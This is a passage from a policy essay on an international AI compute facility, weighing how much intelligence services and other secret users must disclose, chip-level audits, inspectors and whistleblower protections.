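### Secret workloads and the duty to disclose

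Brundage wants the world to be confident that no participating organisation can secretly misuse the project's technology. An intelligence service would want to hide its work from outsiders, which would deny other members the evidence they need for that confidence. A promise from the operator would hardly satisfy a government that suspected the operator's staff.

Disclosure can go further or less far, and each step costs a secret user more:

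| What members learn | Misuse they could spot | What a secret user gives away |
|---|---|---|
| Whether chips are running | Some undeclared training runs | Almost nothing |
| Hours for each user | A military user taking more than its share | When it is busy |
| The stated purpose | Forbidden work, if the user is honest | The kind of project |
| Code and data | Most misuse | Methods, sources and targets |

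Belfield describes a method for the lowest level, in which an auditor sends a cryptographic challenge to randomly chosen chips. A chip that answers late may be busy with an undeclared training run. This method would help enforce a compute cap, but it doesn't show the auditor what a chip is computing, so it can't distinguish a cancer model from a targeting model.

Even a record of computing hours can reveal a secret. If an intelligence service normally uses 500 chips and suddenly uses 5,000, other members will suspect that it is preparing an operation. The operator could publish the figures three months late or combine several users' figures into one total. Either change would protect the service but make it harder for members to notice abuse in time to stop it.

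Petropoulos and colleagues would allow secrecy only as an exception, and would treat hiding information without a clear security reason as grounds for ending a programme. This rule would work well for scientists who are slow to share their results, but an intelligence service would always have a security reason and so would always qualify for the exception.

A facility could let a few security-cleared inspectors from several member countries see the code and data but report to the other members only whether the work followed the rules. A ministry running supply forecasts might agree to that, but an intelligence service would probably refuse if one of the inspectors came from a country it spied on. Trager and colleagues warn that states might try to use a monitoring body to obtain leading laboratories' technology, and an inspector reading a spy agency's code would face even more pressure from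 home to pass it on.

Staff who notice a breach also need permission to report it. Under MAGIC's confidentiality rules, a scientist could go to prison for telling the other members that one member's army was training a forbidden weapons model. Brundage wants strong whistleblowing procedures, and Petropoulos and colleagues want legal protection for people who use them. A facility that hosts secret work would have to exempt reports to the inspectors from every confidentiality agreement. Each member government would have to add the same exemption to its secrecy laws, because scientists could otherwise be prosecuted when they return home.
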